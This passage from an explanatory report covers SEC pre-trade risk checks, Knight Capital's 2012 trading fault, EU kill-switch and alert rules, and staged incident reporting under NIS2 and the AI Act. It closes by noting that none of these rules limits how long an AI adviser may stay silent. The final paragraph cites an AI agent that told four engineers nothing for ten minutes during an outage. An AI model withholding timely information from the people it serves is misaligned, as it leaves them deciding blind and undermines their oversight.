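Such checks can be extremely fast. The broker Lime claimed that its checks added less than 250 billionths of a second in each direction, according to A-Team Insight. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* describes a product that tests quantity, value and price limits in under half a millionth of a second. Both figures come from the sellers. Races for stale quotes are so short that even half a millionth of a second could matter to a firm in one. But if its competitors have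 to run the same checks, the firm loses only the difference between the time its checks take and the time theirs take.

The checks are fast because people do the difficult work beforehand. A broker studies the customer's business and finances, sets a limit and reviews its controls at least once a year. When an order arrives, the program only has to compare a few numbers. The SEC lets brokers look for fraud and manipulation after the trade, because detecting them usually requires a pattern of trades and some judgement.

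These checks test the order but not the reason for it. If a program bought shares because of the false tariff headline in 2025, its orders could have passed every check as long as their size and price were normal. A firm whose agent trades on news therefore still has to decide how much of the news to verify.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American broker, was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that the eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and that a signal meant for the new software activated it. The old function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more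 orders.

The market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August. Over about 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders. Knight ultimately lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

A program that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it could have caught the fault almost immediately. Knight had no such program. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. Senior staff saw the account growing, but their monitor did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

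From about 8:01, nearly 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so Knight missed the warning.

Staff then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Such a rollback is often a good first step in an outage, but it activated the old function on those servers too. Comparing the servers first might have shown that only one was malfunctioning, though even a three-minute comparison would have cost about $30 million at the average rate of loss.

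The best temporary measure was to disconnect the system from the market, which would have stopped the unwanted trades whatever their cause. Staff could then have compared the servers without losing millions more to new trades. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of what the fault had cost the firm, so the loss was probably the stronger lesson for other brokers. Some brokers still have weak controls. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists a lack of reasonable order limits among its findings.

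The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that use algorithms to trade to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. Staff can use this "kill functionality" without knowing what has gone wrong. But it cannot reverse completed trades, so a firm in Knight's position would also have to stop its system from sending new orders.

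The European Commission also requires checks before each order and real-time alerts about signs of disorderly trading. Article 16 of its regulation requires the monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. This rule limits how long a machine may stay silent, but it applies to alerts about a firm's trading, not to advice from an AI agent.

### Reporting an incident before the facts are known

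The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, covers organisations such as energy companies, hospitals and cloud providers. Under Article 23, they must report a significant incident to the authorities in stages. The first two deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident.

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and whether other countries could be affected |
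| Incident notification | 72 hours | Updated facts, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical signs of an intrusion |
| Final report | One month after the notification | A detailed description, the likely root cause and the measures taken |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead. It then sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

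The early warning is a provisional answer that the law requires. If a hospital's record system fails and its staff suspect an attack, the hospital must report the suspicion within 24 hours, even if it is still investigating and has no proof. If it finds on the second day that a faulty update caused the failure, it can correct the report in the 72-hour notification.

An early report lets other people act before anyone knows the cause. If three hospitals report similar failures on the same day, the authorities can warn a fourth. The directive also removes one reason to stay quiet, because reporting an incident does not in itself increase the organisation's liability. But a wrong suspicion can spread too, as Unit 42's claim about the PHP flaws did for two days, so the authorities need to say in the warning what is uncertain.

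The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The deadline is at most 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. To meet the deadline, the provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, which could also affect when this duty begins for some systems.

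These deadlines are all too long to help the people handling an outage. Cloudflare's services were working normally within six hours of the first errors, so a company with a similar outage could repair it before its first report was due. The staged format would suit an agent well, but the deadlines would have to be in minutes.

### What the rules leave open

None of these rules limits how long an AI adviser may stay silent. The FDA's fourth criterion concerns whether a doctor has time to review a recommendation, not how soon the recommendation must arrive. The SEC requires brokers to stop certain orders, but it doesn't require their agents to advise traders by a certain time. NIS2 and the AI Act require organisations to report to the authorities, so a company could meet every deadline even if its agent told the engineers nothing.

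The rules do not require an adviser to say that it is still checking, either. The FDA recommends that exempt software tell the professional about missing, corrupted or unexpected data. This would help a doctor judge an answer once it arrives, but not decide whether to wait for it. The currency dealers' code of conduct on last look comes closer because it asks dealers to disclose how long their checks can take, but it does not cover AI advisers. The rules also do not settle who is responsible for what people decide while they wait.

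The agent that said nothing to four engineers for ten minutes would not have broken any of these rules. A shop or hospital that wants to limit how long an agent can stay silent has to set that limit itself, in the agent's instructions or in its contract with the supplier.
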